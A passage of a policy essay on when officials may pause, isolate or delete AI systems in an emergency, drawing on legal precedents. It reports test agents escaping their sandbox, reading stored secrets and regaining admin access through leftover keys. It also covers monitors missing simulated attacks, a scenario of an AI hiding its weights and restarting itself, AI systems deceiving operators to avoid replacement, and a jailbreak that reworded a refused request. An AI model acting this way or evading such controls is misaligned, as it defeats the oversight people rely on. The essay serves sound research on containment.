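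An irreversible step would have added little, though. Hugging Face couldn't have deleted a model that it couldn't identify. OpenAI could have deleted the model, but the agents were running on its servers, so stopping the test had the same immediate effect. This is probably true more generally, because officials who control the machines can usually switch a system off without deleting it, and deleting the owner's copy doesn't stop copies on machines they don't control. Deletion has a clear advantage in cases like the duty officer's, where one key makes every copy readable, or where a system might regain control of the machines after someone switches them off.

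OpenAI's worst mistake was not pausing the test, which was a reversible step. One of its teams had noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. A month later, the staff on call decided against a pause that would have lost a few days' work. The incident responders still didn't understand why the message board mattered when they rebuilt the store in July.

Schneier thinks the incident would have been an international crisis if the model had belonged to a Chinese company. An American official could not have ordered that company to pause anything. Hugging Face could still have fixed its security flaws and replaced its credentials, so its own defences would have mattered even more.

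### Deciding within minutes

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of a machine outside their sandbox.

OpenAI now uses an AI monitor to read the agents' written reasoning and actions, and severe alerts go to staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a system that would stop a test automatically if nobody responded to an alert. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

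The 30-minute rule works because a pause is easy to undo. If nine in ten alerts are false, staff lose some time on nine tests and stop the one with a real problem. The same rule would not make sense for deletion, which cannot be undone.

Such a rule depends on reliable alerts. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has said that a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its own monitors, they missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. OpenAI's monitoring also takes a lot of compute, as the title of The Next Web's article indicates.

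OpenAI is also developing tools that would let responders find and halt every test of a particular kind across the company. But faster tools wouldn't have saved much time on 19 July, because the delay came before anyone gave the order.

OpenAI's next action is better evidence for reversible steps. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model mainly behind the break-in and of the models derived from it. It moved the weights to restricted storage instead of deleting them, so it could still restore the model. But OpenAI acted voluntarily, on computers it controlled, and an official dealing with an unwilling company would have a harder time.

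Repairs after an incident may not be enough either. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports a warning from researchers that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### When containment ends too early

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes containment, which stops a system, from threat neutralisation, which makes it safe to switch everything back on. Containment takes away what a system needs to operate, such as data centres, networks and power, but may leave the system itself intact. If officials lift containment before neutralising the threat, they will face it again.

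Gruetzemacher imagines a system that hides pieces of its weights on many people's phones and computers. A small program monitors the news, and when it finds reports that the emergency is ending, it puts the pieces together and restarts the system. The scenario is speculative, and a system running that way would be very slow.

OpenAI made simpler versions of the same mistake in July. It took the shared store offline, fixed the flaw it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. Six minutes after midnight UTC, agents were back on the internet through a different flaw. Then on 19 July, agents using another internal model found a key and some code still in the store, left there by the earlier agents before they were stopped. The new agents used these to make themselves administrators again.

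A temporary order can be hard to extend even if it works. Suppose a law lets an official isolate an AI system for two weeks, after which a court must approve any extension. The official has to show that the danger remains, but if the isolation has worked, nothing will have happened in those two weeks to reveal whether the system is dead or dormant.

The absence of any sign of hidden copies is only weak evidence that none exist. Suppose there was initially a 50 per cent chance that hidden copies existed and, if they did, a 20 per cent chance that they would be detected within two weeks. If nobody has detected any by then, the chance that they exist has fallen only to 0.4/0.9, or 44 per cent. But the owner has lost two weeks' business and can point out that nothing has gone wrong, so a judge might well let the order expire.

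Time limits are still useful for preventing endless shutdowns. Gruetzemacher distinguishes between accidents and adversaries. If several systems have accidentally set each other off, as trading programs do in a stock-market crash, an automatic cut-off that resets quickly may be enough. If a system is working against the people trying to stop it, he would keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. A court could apply the same approach by asking investigators what they have searched and what remains, and requiring them to show progress before each extension.

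Operators can also bring systems back in stages. In June 2026 the American government forced two of Anthropic's models offline because of a method of getting round their safeguards. Anthropic trained a filter to block the method, and access returned step by step until 1 July. Perez notes that current laws on stopping AI almost entirely neglect the return to service. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode" while engineers check them.

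Neutralisation can usually stay within the reversibility limit, even though it often means deleting things. Investigators can erase every stray copy as long as they keep one sealed preservation copy. They would need more care with other people's machines, since wiping one could destroy data that exists nowhere else. Someone could steal the sealed copy or switch it on by mistake, but a court can consider that risk later, without the same time pressure.

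### Extreme measures

If an AI system had spread too widely for ordinary halts to work, officials might consider much more drastic measures. Gruetzemacher describes a 2025 RAND analysis by Vermeer that covers three kinds: using AI against AI, shutting down the internet, and setting off nuclear weapons high above the Earth to produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can wreck electronics and power grids.

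| Measure | Intended effect | How it could fail | Harm to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hunter/killer" AI | Finds and removes the escaped system, machine by machine | The escaped system may hide or fight back | Another powerful AI system loose on other people's computers |
| "Digital vermin" | Spreads quickly and uses up the computing power that the escaped system needs | It may lose the competition | Slow or unusable computers everywhere it spreads |
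| Internet shutdown | Stops copies from spreading or coordinating | Some connections stay up, and isolated copies keep running | Disruption to payments, hospitals and the emergency response itself |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Disables computers and their power supply over a large area | Shielded and distant machines survive | Possibly mass deaths from the loss of power, water, food and medical care |

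Releasing either of the two AI tools may be irreversible, even though they sound like the least destructive options. To be effective, a hunter would probably need to be as unconstrained as the system it was hunting, and officials might not be able to recall it afterwards. Something similar happened on a small scale in August 2003, when someone released Welchia, a computer worm that removed another worm, Blaster, and installed the patch that kept Blaster out. Welchia's own traffic then clogged networks, including the US Navy's. Gruetzemacher thinks tools like these would be more useful for clearing up after containment, because they can't cut off a system's computing power or electricity at once.

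Engineers can reverse an internet shutdown, but Vermeer considers a complete global shutdown particularly difficult. A partial shutdown could slow an AI system down, though copies of it would probably keep spreading. The shutdown would also hamper the people trying to find those copies and repair the flaws the copies exploit.

An electromagnetic pulse would do by far the most harm and might still fail. An explosion 400 kilometres up can directly affect only places in its line of sight, about 3 per cent of the Earth's surface, so covering the whole planet would take more than thirty explosions. Gruetzemacher expects shutdowns of critical infrastructure on this scale to have side effects for billions of people, and would reserve them for cases where humanity was about to lose control of its future.

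The formula gives some idea of how sure an official would have to be that the danger is real. Suppose that reversible steps have failed completely (*r* = 0), that the pulse would avert half of the loss (*s* = 0.5), and that it would itself do 40 per cent as much damage as the escaped system (*D* = 0.4*L*). The probability that the danger is real would then have to exceed 0.4/0.5, or 80 per cent. If the pulse averted less than 40 per cent of the loss, even certainty that the danger was real would not justify it. Officials are unlikely to know these figures even roughly, and they could not test the pulse first.

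### Making it safer to wait

Governments and companies can do more before an emergency to improve their chances. One approach is to make computing stop unless someone allows it to continue. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed AI chips that would need a licence to run. A licence might last 24 hours, after which the chip would stop unless it received a new one with a digital signature it could verify.

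Licences that expire reverse the effect of doing nothing. If officials can't agree, or nobody can reach the person in charge, the chips stop by themselves. With a 24-hour licence, a chip would run for up to 24 hours, and 12 on average, after officials decided not to renew. Shorter licences would stop it sooner.

Shorter licences would also leave less time to repair the renewal service if it broke down. If a data centre rented out 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, a fault that stopped them all for a day would cost it $4.8 million in rent, and its customers could lose far more. The hospital from the earlier example would lose its scheduling system because of a fault unrelated to its own model. Exempting hospitals would help, but a dangerous system could then try to run on a hospital's chips.

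The political risk may be greater. Whoever issues the licences could shut down a rival by not renewing its licence, and a court would have no order to cancel. Lawmakers could make this abuse harder by letting any one of several independent bodies renew a licence, but then a single careless body could keep a dangerous system running.

Controls built into chips aren't ready either. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) give them the lowest readiness rating, meaning important parts remain undefined and working prototypes are lacking. Axios reports that versions exist but would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to agree to require the controls, and chips already in use would lack them for years. By contrast, Barnett and colleagues see no technical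 obstacle to data-centre controls, such as switches that shut off a centre's chips. Governments could start with those, though they depend more on the people running the centre.

The other approach is to delay when an agent's actions become final. A bank could hold an agent's payments for an hour, and a storage company could keep deleted files for thirty days, so that someone could cancel the action with little harm. OpenAI's coding agent already has an option to send risky actions to a second model for review before they go ahead. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the July runs it tested.

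How much time delays add depends on which actions they cover. If an agent takes 200 steps to finish a task and has to wait ten minutes after each one, the task takes an extra 33 hours. If only five of the steps affect anyone outside the company, delaying just those adds 50 minutes. The agent can also keep working while a payment is pending, but someone may then have to undo the later steps if the payment turns out to be a mistake. Some uses can't tolerate any delay, such as defending a network against an attack in progress.

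A delay doesn't help when the harm is immediate, as when an agent reads a secret and passes it on. It also fails if the agent can avoid it. The agents in July got out through a software store that nobody meant them to use for communication, so a delay on their official tools would have missed much of what they did. Banks, storage companies and other services therefore need their own delays.

The most useful delay for the duty officer would be on files leaving the company. If the network held every large transfer for six hours, files that someone tried to send just before two in the morning would still be there at nearly eight, when the staff who run the backups could say whether they recognised them. Thieves could split the files into small pieces, so the rule would have to cover the total amount leaving each day. The delay would also keep the company's backups six hours out of date, so it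 could lose that much work if its own servers failed.

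## How often emergency decisions about AI would be wrong or misused

Extra time helps most when an alarm turns out to be false. If real emergencies are rare, most alarms will be false, even with a good detector.

Suppose a detector checks one company's AI systems every day, and a real emergency occurs on one day in 1,000. The detector catches 95 per cent of emergencies and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of ordinary days. Over 100,000 days, it would catch 95 of the 100 emergencies and raise 999 false alarms on the 99,900 ordinary days. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, or about 8.7 per cent, would be correct.

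An official who destroyed the key after every alarm would be wrong more than nine times in ten, needlessly destroying 999 models at a cost of $400 million each. But the official would be right 8.7 per cent of the time, which is above the 6.7 per cent threshold in the earlier example, so destroying the key would still be better than relying on the reversible step. Using that example's numbers, the total loss after all 1,094 alarms would be 31,380 units instead of 38,000.

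This result is sensitive to its assumptions. If the detector caught only half of all emergencies, 4.8 per cent of its alarms would be right, which is below the threshold. The monitoring tests that Axios described, in which Anthropic's monitors never caught half of the simulated attacks, suggest that a 95 per cent detection rate is optimistic. If only one day in 10,000 had an emergency, fewer than 1 per cent of alarms would be right.

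The best way to improve the odds is to reduce false alarms. With one false alarm per 1,000 ordinary days instead of ten, almost half of all alarms would be right.

### Starting the engines

Nobody knows how often emergency decisions about AI would be wrong or misused, but the American missile-warning system has a long record of alarms about a very rare event. In 1979 and 1980, its officers held 1,500 to 2,000 conference calls a year about possible launches, none of which was an attack. They judged fewer than 100 a year potentially threatening to North America, according to *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction based on declassified documents and a Senate report.

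The worst false alarms came from computers. On 9 November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack got into the live display at NORAD, the command that watches for missiles. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes an account in which an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to phone Carter, the aide called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. By then ten fighters had taken off, and the president's emergency command plane had left without him.

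At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes, the duty controller had ordered crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD's sensors detected nothing, and the crews soon switched off the engines but stayed aboard. The alert lasted 33 minutes, during which more false missiles appeared on the displays and a command plane took off in the Pacific. The cause was probably a 46-cent chip that put 2s in place of zeros in a routine message.

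Starting the engines let the officers respond within minutes to evidence that was far too weak to justify an attack. When the alarm proved false, they could switch the engines off. In a memo that Time quotes, Harold Brown, the defence secretary, assured Carter there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken" on ambiguous computer information. Officials also tightened the rules after the June alarms, requiring NORAD's commander to determine that the country was under attack before forces went beyond precautions.

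Even reversible preparations carried some risk. Soviet officers might have noticed the American alert and started their own. When reporters asked about this, a defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as America's. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officers might have launched bombers if the alarms had come during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. GAO, the American government's audit office, later told Congress that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". When the same fault recurred on 6 June, Strategic Air Command again ordered its crews to start their engines, even though everyone knew by then that the system was producing false messages.

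The missile officers could check the faulty display against radars and satellites, but an official dealing with an AI company might have only the company's logs.

### The wrong enemy

Officials can also be right that there is an emergency and wrong about who caused it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which RAND explored this problem. RAND ran it four times from spring 2025, with fifty people in all. Current and former officials and policy analysts played the president's senior security advisers. They learned that a cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that similar attacks were happening around the world. The briefing did not identify the attacker. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, had spread worldwide and were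 taking over factories.

In the first round, the players could not settle on a response because they could not tell whether the attack came from China, terrorists or a rogue AI. They wanted a quick way to trace an AI agent to its owner and to tell an accident from an attack. They would treat a Chinese attack as an act of war and mobilise to pre-empt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait, but if the attacker was a rogue AI, they would need China's help at once to lock down networks. Smith and colleagues report that players regarded these options as mutually exclusive.

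Either response would also be hard to reverse. A mobilisation could start a war even if the president soon called it off, and sharing details of American networks with China would be a damaging mistake if China had been the attacker. Players still moved towards more aggressive responses because they were unsure whether more attacks would follow. In the second round, some thought that civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others warned that the country could need those machines to recover.

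The players did find some steps worth taking before anyone knew who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. The exercise can't show how often real officials would guess wrong, because its designers chose the scenario and the answer.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the American government had to make a real decision of this kind. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work, while Fable 5 went to the public with filters to block dangerous requests. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that, according to a source close to the company, Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and nobody had objected.

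On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way round the safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. An Anthropic source says officials phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", but gave no details.

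Anthropic did not comply. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Department that required a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees, could have access to either model. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut everyone out, and Fable was gone by about 10 p.m. That seems to have been the intention. When Dario Amodei told the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, on a call that evening that the order meant Anthropic couldn't have the model out, Lutnick replied, "That's the point," according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #3*.

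For four days, the public didn't know which law the government had used. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, though Perez still describes the legal basis as unstated. The department had relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets officials require a licence when exports might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The department didn't say in the letter which military uses officials feared.

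Neither power fit the situation well. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had consistently held that using software over the internet is not an export. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told Congress in July that a letter of this kind did not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

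### What the evidence showed

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. Sacks said the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model. Kessler later denied that the decision rested on a phone call and said it came from the government's own evaluation of the risks.

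Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence. The company understood the method to be asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. The flaws Fable found were minor and already known, and other public models could find them too.

Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, supported this account. Amazon's researchers had used code with known flaws and new code with planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems, so they asked it to "fix this code" and then took several manual steps to turn its repairs into test scripts. Weaker models found the same flaws when Anthropic later tested them. In one case, Fable also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model that Anthropic tested could do the same, according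 to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The government's best reply is that if a safeguard fails on a harmless request, it may also fail on a dangerous one. thezvi takes this argument seriously in general but rejects it here, because nobody had shown that the method let Fable do anything dangerous that weaker models couldn't. The order was probably an overreaction based on the published evidence, though officials may have known things they didn't publish.

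It is harder to tell whether they also misused the power. The Defense Department had already blacklisted Anthropic, and the department's head, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. But an official told Axios that no other model had reached Mythos's level, which would explain why the government treated Anthropic differently even if it held no grudge. Outsiders can't tell a mistaken order from a vindictive one if officials keep their evidence secret.

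### If the order had been irreversible

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a group of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the group included more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable was available again on 1 July. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests.

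Suppose instead that officials had ordered Anthropic to delete both models at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. Anthropic could still have shown that weaker models found the same flaws, but nobody could have tested whether the method made Fable more dangerous than those models, or whether a better filter would fix it. By 26 June there would have been nothing to restore. Deletion would have added no protection, because Anthropic could already cut off every user by switching the models off.

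We can't assume that officials would have ordered a deletion on the same evidence. They may have moved so quickly because they knew they could lift the order later. Even thezvi, who calls the government's case nonsense, thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable down when officials asked and argued with them afterwards. That advice makes sense only because the company could put the model back.

The reversible order still had lasting effects. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that allies lost a tool for defending their networks while the order was in force. A customer sued the government, and Anthropic promised to expand officials' early access to future models. The government also kept bargaining power after lifting the order. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the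 government's voluntary process for releasing models.

### Faked emergencies

The June order shows that one company's report can help take another company's product off the market within a day. Nobody has shown that Amazon or the other companies acted in bad faith, but a dishonest rival could exaggerate a finding to get the same result. If officials could order a deletion, that rival might remove a competing model permanently instead of for two weeks.

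An intruder could trick the duty officer in a similar way. Properly encrypted weights look like random data to anyone without the key. An intruder who got into the network but couldn't reach the key could send out a terabyte of random numbers, create suspicious activity near the server holding the key, and wait for the officer to have the key destroyed. A foreign state that had failed to steal a model could use this trick to get its rival to destroy it. The senators who investigated the 1980 missile alarms had a similar worry, that an enemy might feed false data into the warning system to cause confusion.

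The AI system might also tamper with the evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists evidence that AI systems can fabricate data to deceive their operators and delete the models meant to replace them. A system with access to the logs could hide its own misconduct or make another model look dangerous. Perez also describes theorems by Elliott Thornley showing that agents meeting fairly modest conditions will often try to prevent or cause their own shutdown.

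The calculation about false alarms is too optimistic because it assumes they occur at random. An adversary can produce them on purpose, and would do so when an official was most likely to believe them.

Attackers could also target the systems built to shut down AI. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes the general objection in its title. An attacker who took over a shutdown system could turn off the models that hospitals use or the ones defending a network during an attack. Engineers could restart suspended models once they regained control, but if the system could also delete models, the attacker could do permanent damage without stealing anything.

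### Mistakes of inaction

Doing nothing also has an error rate. An official who ignored every alarm in the opening example would be right about 91 per cent of them but would miss all 100 emergencies. After the OpenAI break-in, Rep. Lieu's office complained in *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) that the models had "roamed the internet unchecked for four days". Within about a month, the government shut down a model on weak evidence and a company failed to pause a test despite good evidence. Lieu's complaint supports a power to suspend models, since a pause would have been enough.

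False alarms can also lead to inaction later. After the 1979 missile alarm, Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote that such alerts were not rare and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me".

A more sensitive detector catches more emergencies but causes more false alarms. Adding a second detector can help reduce both missed emergencies and false alarms if officials decide in advance what each combination of alarms allows them to do. Suppose the second detector is as accurate as the first and their mistakes are unrelated.

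| What counts as an alarm, over 100,000 days | Emergencies caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original detector sounds | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| At least one of the two sounds | Almost 100 | 1,988 | 4.8% |
| Both sound | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Officials could isolate a system whenever either detector raised an alarm and consider a permanent step only when both did. They would then respond to almost every emergency, at least by isolating the system, and only about one in ten of the permanent steps would be a mistake. But this works only if the isolation holds long enough for the other detector to confirm the danger, and if the two detectors are independent. If both rely on the same logs, one forged file could trigger both.

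Officials would also have to agree on what to look for. The Institute for Security and Technology proposes seven indicators that people are losing control of an AI system, including deception, efforts to avoid shutdown and unauthorised attempts to obtain resources. It combines them into warning levels from 0, normal operation, to 5, where controls have broken down and corrective measures no longer work. Governments and companies would agree in advance how to respond at each level.

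The July break-in would have been hard to place on this scale. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research or controlled tests, while level 4 includes measurable harm. The agents were taking a test, but they caused harm on another company's servers. The highest level is little use for deciding when to take an irreversible step, because by then such a step may no longer work. Nobody has measured how often these indicators appear when there is no emergency, so officials can't yet calculate how many false alarms they would cause.

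A narrower scale might have helped in June. Anthropic has proposed scoring each method of getting round a model's safeguards by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's method would have scored low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic had compared Fable with other public models by the time it published its statement on 12 June. If the government had agreed beforehand that such a comparison mattered, its own experts could have repeated it before the letter went out. Government experts would need to run the tests themselves, because Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which also sell AI products.

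## Irreversible emergency powers that the law already grants

In several fields outside AI, the law lets officials destroy something on uncertain evidence and leaves a court to decide afterwards whether they were right. The oldest of these powers deals with fire.

### Houses in the path of a fire

On 24 December 1849, a fire was spreading through San Francisco. John Geary, the alcalde (the city's chief magistrate), blew up a house and shop with gunpowder to stop it. Pascal Surocco and the other owners were still removing their stock at the time. They sued Geary for $65,000, and a trial court awarded them $7,500. The Supreme Court of California overturned the award in *Surocco v. Geary* in 1853.

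The court held that someone who destroys a house to stop a fire from spreading owes the owner nothing if they acted in good faith and under apparent necessity. It reasoned that under a different rule "one stubborn person might involve a whole city in ruin". The person giving the order has to judge the danger, because the owner's judgement is "clouded by interest". If there was no necessity, real or apparent, the person who gave the order has to pay, and "in every case the necessity must be clearly shown".

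Geary could easily show this. The fire reached the site within minutes and burned on past it, so the house would have been lost anyway. In the earlier formula, *D* counts only what the owners would otherwise have kept, so it was close to zero for the building. It was higher for the stock, much of which they could have carried out in time. The court denied compensation for the stock too, because waiting for owners to empty their buildings would often make the demolition useless.

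Other owners had a better case and still lost. In *Dunbar v. Alcalde of San Francisco* (1850), referees found that the same fire would not inevitably have destroyed a building that the alcalde had ordered blown up. The California Supreme Court ruled that the city did not have to pay, and confirmed this a year later in *Correas v. City of San Francisco*. An owner whose house only appeared certain to burn could therefore get nothing from the city, and nothing from the official either if the mistake was honest.

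The judges in Surocco's case admitted that their rule would cause hardship and hoped the legislature would provide for compensation. New York already had a statute that let the mayor order the destruction of any building he considered hazardous and provided compensation for the owners. *American Print Works v. Lawrence*, by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, describes how the mayor used it during the great fire of December 1835.

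### Food destroyed before a hearing

The U.S. Supreme Court's *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908) allowed officials to destroy spoiled food without first holding a hearing, even when, unlike in a fire, there was time for one. In October 1906, Chicago health inspectors told a cold-storage company to hand over forty-seven barrels of poultry, which they said had gone bad. A city ordinance required them to destroy such food at once. When the company refused, the inspectors shut down its whole warehouse until it gave in.

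The company's argument resembled the case for the reversibility limit. The company said that the poultry would stay in the same condition for three months, so the city could leave it in the freezer and hold a hearing first. The court replied that someone would have to make sure the barrels stayed there, that a guard would cost money and might fail, and that the hearing could drag on. It concluded that a legislature could reasonably decide to have unfit food destroyed before a hearing.

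Owners could get a hearing afterwards by suing. The inspectors' opinion that the food was bad was not binding, and they had to prove to a jury that they had been right. This is stricter than the rule for fires, where an honest and reasonable mistake was a defence. The court quoted a Massachusetts case about a horse that officials had killed because they thought it had a contagious disease. If a statute provides no compensation, officials may have to act "at their peril".

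The company's lawyers pointed out that destroying the poultry would also destroy the evidence that it was wholesome. Putting the burden of proof on the inspectors partly answers this objection, because they lose if neither side can prove what condition the poultry was in. But the inspectors would still be the main witnesses to what was in the barrels. The court could have required the inspectors to keep a sample but didn't.

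The court was harsher about closing the warehouse, which it said seemed "arbitrary and wholly indefensible", although the inspectors could have reopened it at any time. The warehouse held about $2 million worth of food on an average day, and almost none of it had drawn complaints. Destroying forty-seven barrels would have done far less damage than keeping the rest of the food from its owners.

### Bombing a shipwreck

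The tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground on a reef off Cornwall on 18 March 1967, carrying about 119,000 tonnes of crude oil. The prime minister, Harold Wilson, told Parliament that the government had given a salvage company until the last of the high spring tides, ten days after the wreck, to float the ship off. Representatives of the ship's and cargo's owners did not object to trying this first (Hansard, "Torrey Canyon", 1967).

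The alternative was to bomb the ship and burn the oil. Wilson called this "a great gamble", because bombs could release up to 90,000 more tons of oil without igniting it. Scientists had burned 1,000 gallons of the same kind of oil on a lake but failed to light a slick at sea. Then gales broke the ship into three pieces. With no ship left to save, there was much less reason to wait, and aircraft bombed the wreck over three days.

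Accounts of the result differ. Wilson told Parliament that the oil had caught fire, while Marine Link, a shipping publication, reports that the bombs failed to ignite it. *TORREY CANYON, United Kingdom, 1967*, by ITOPF, a spill-response organisation founded after the wreck, calls the bombing partially successful. The ship lost its entire cargo, and oil reached Cornwall, the Channel Islands and Brittany. Much of the environmental damage came from the detergents that crews used to break up the oil, often pouring them undiluted onto beaches. The detergents did more lasting harm than the bombing, though they sound much less drastic.

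The reef was outside British waters, and the ship was registered in Liberia. Wilson insisted that legal worries had never held the government back, but he also wanted new international rules. They came two years later in a treaty, whose text is in PacLII's *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas* (1969):

- After an accident at sea, a coastal state may take the measures necessary to deal with a "grave and imminent danger" of oil pollution that it can reasonably expect to have major harmful consequences.
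- It must first consult the other states affected, especially the one where the ship is registered, and notify anyone whose interests it knows are at stake. In cases of extreme urgency, it may act at once and notify them afterwards.
- The measures must be proportionate to the damage, go no further than reasonably necessary, and stop once they have achieved their purpose.
- A state that goes too far must pay for the extra damage. If the parties can't agree, either side can take the dispute to conciliation and then arbitration.

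To judge proportionality, the state has to consider how large the damage would be if it did nothing (*L* in the formula), how likely that damage is (*p*), how likely the measure is to work (*s*), and how much damage the measure itself may do (*D*). The treaty doesn't separately require the state to consider what a milder measure would achieve (*r*), but a state that could have prevented the damage by towing the ship away would struggle to show that bombing it was necessary.

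IMO's *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas*, a summary by the UN's shipping agency, says that a 1973 protocol extended the treaty to other dangerous substances, most of them on a list that governments can update. A state may also act against an unlisted substance, but it must then prove that the danger was comparable to that of a listed one. Lawmakers can therefore provide for dangers they haven't foreseen without leaving it entirely to the official to decide when the power applies.

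### Deleting malware from other people's computers

The closest precedent for removing unauthorised copies of an AI model is the FBI's deletion of malicious software (*malware*) from private computers. In early 2021, hackers broke into email servers running Microsoft Exchange and left *web shells*, small programs that let them return. Microsoft published a fix in March, and owners removed the web shells from thousands of machines. Hundreds remained at the end of the month, according to the Justice Department (2021). The FBI asked a federal magistrate judge in Houston for a warrant to delete one group's web shells.

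Lowery and McIntyre (2021), in *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents and [Proposed] Order*, made the FBI's application public. The FBI planned to work in this order:

1. List the exact location of every web shell it wanted to delete.
2. Test the deletion command on one of its own servers, and brief an outside expert on the code.
3. Copy each web shell as evidence.
4. Send a command through the web shell that made the server delete it.
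5. Tell the owners, within 30 days unless the court allowed longer.

The warrant gave the FBI fourteen days from 9 April to remove the web shells and did not allow it to change anything else on the servers. The operation was over by 13 April. The FBI removed the web shells but did not repair the flaw that had let the hackers in or look for other malware.

In December 2023 the FBI disrupted a *botnet*, a network of hijacked devices, that Chinese state hackers were using to hide their attacks on American infrastructure. The Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking* (2024) describes both permanent and temporary steps. The FBI deleted the malware from hundreds of home and small-office routers and blocked their connections to the botnet. An owner could undo the blocking by restarting the router, but this left it open to reinfection.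 A month later, in an operation against a Russian botnet, the FBI "reversibly modified" the routers' firewall rules, according to the Justice Department. The department said owners could also restore their old settings after the FBI reset hijacked routers in more than 23 states in 2026.

In all these operations, the FBI deleted only files that owners had no reason to want, and it made its changes to owners' settings reversible. The Exchange operation would even have met the reversibility limit, because the FBI kept copies of what it deleted. Officials also didn't act alone, since a judge had approved the warrant beforehand. The FBI cases are therefore a good model for cleaning up stray AI copies but a weak argument for an exception.

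The operations were also slow. The warrant in the Exchange case took effect more than five weeks after Microsoft's announcement. According to the Justice Department, a campaign against another kind of malware, PlugX, took nine successive warrants between August 2024 and January 2025 and removed it from about 4,258 American computers and networks. Judges can approve a warrant within hours, but finding every copy of the malware and testing a safe way to delete it takes longer.

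Timothy Edgar, a former White House privacy official, thinks the judges considered the wrong question. In *Recent Botnet Takedowns Allow U.S. Government to Reach Into Private Devices* (2024), he points out that a magistrate hears only the government's side and decides whether there is probable cause, not whether the operation is safe or likely to work. He fears officials could use the same reasoning to delete other software that a prosecutor considers illegal. He wants Congress to authorise these operations separately, let judges seek independent technical advice, and require an audit afterwards.

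Bloomberg Law's *The FBI's New Malware Eradication Service Is on Thin Legal Ice* also doubts that a rule about searches was meant for removing code. The Conversation's *The FBI is breaking into corporate computers to remove malicious code* notes that the law had not settled who would pay if the FBI damaged a private computer. Even clear conditions may not be enough. *Government Hacking*, a Yale Law Journal article, reviewed unsealed court filings and found that the government had a "spotty compliance record" with the procedures for such searches.

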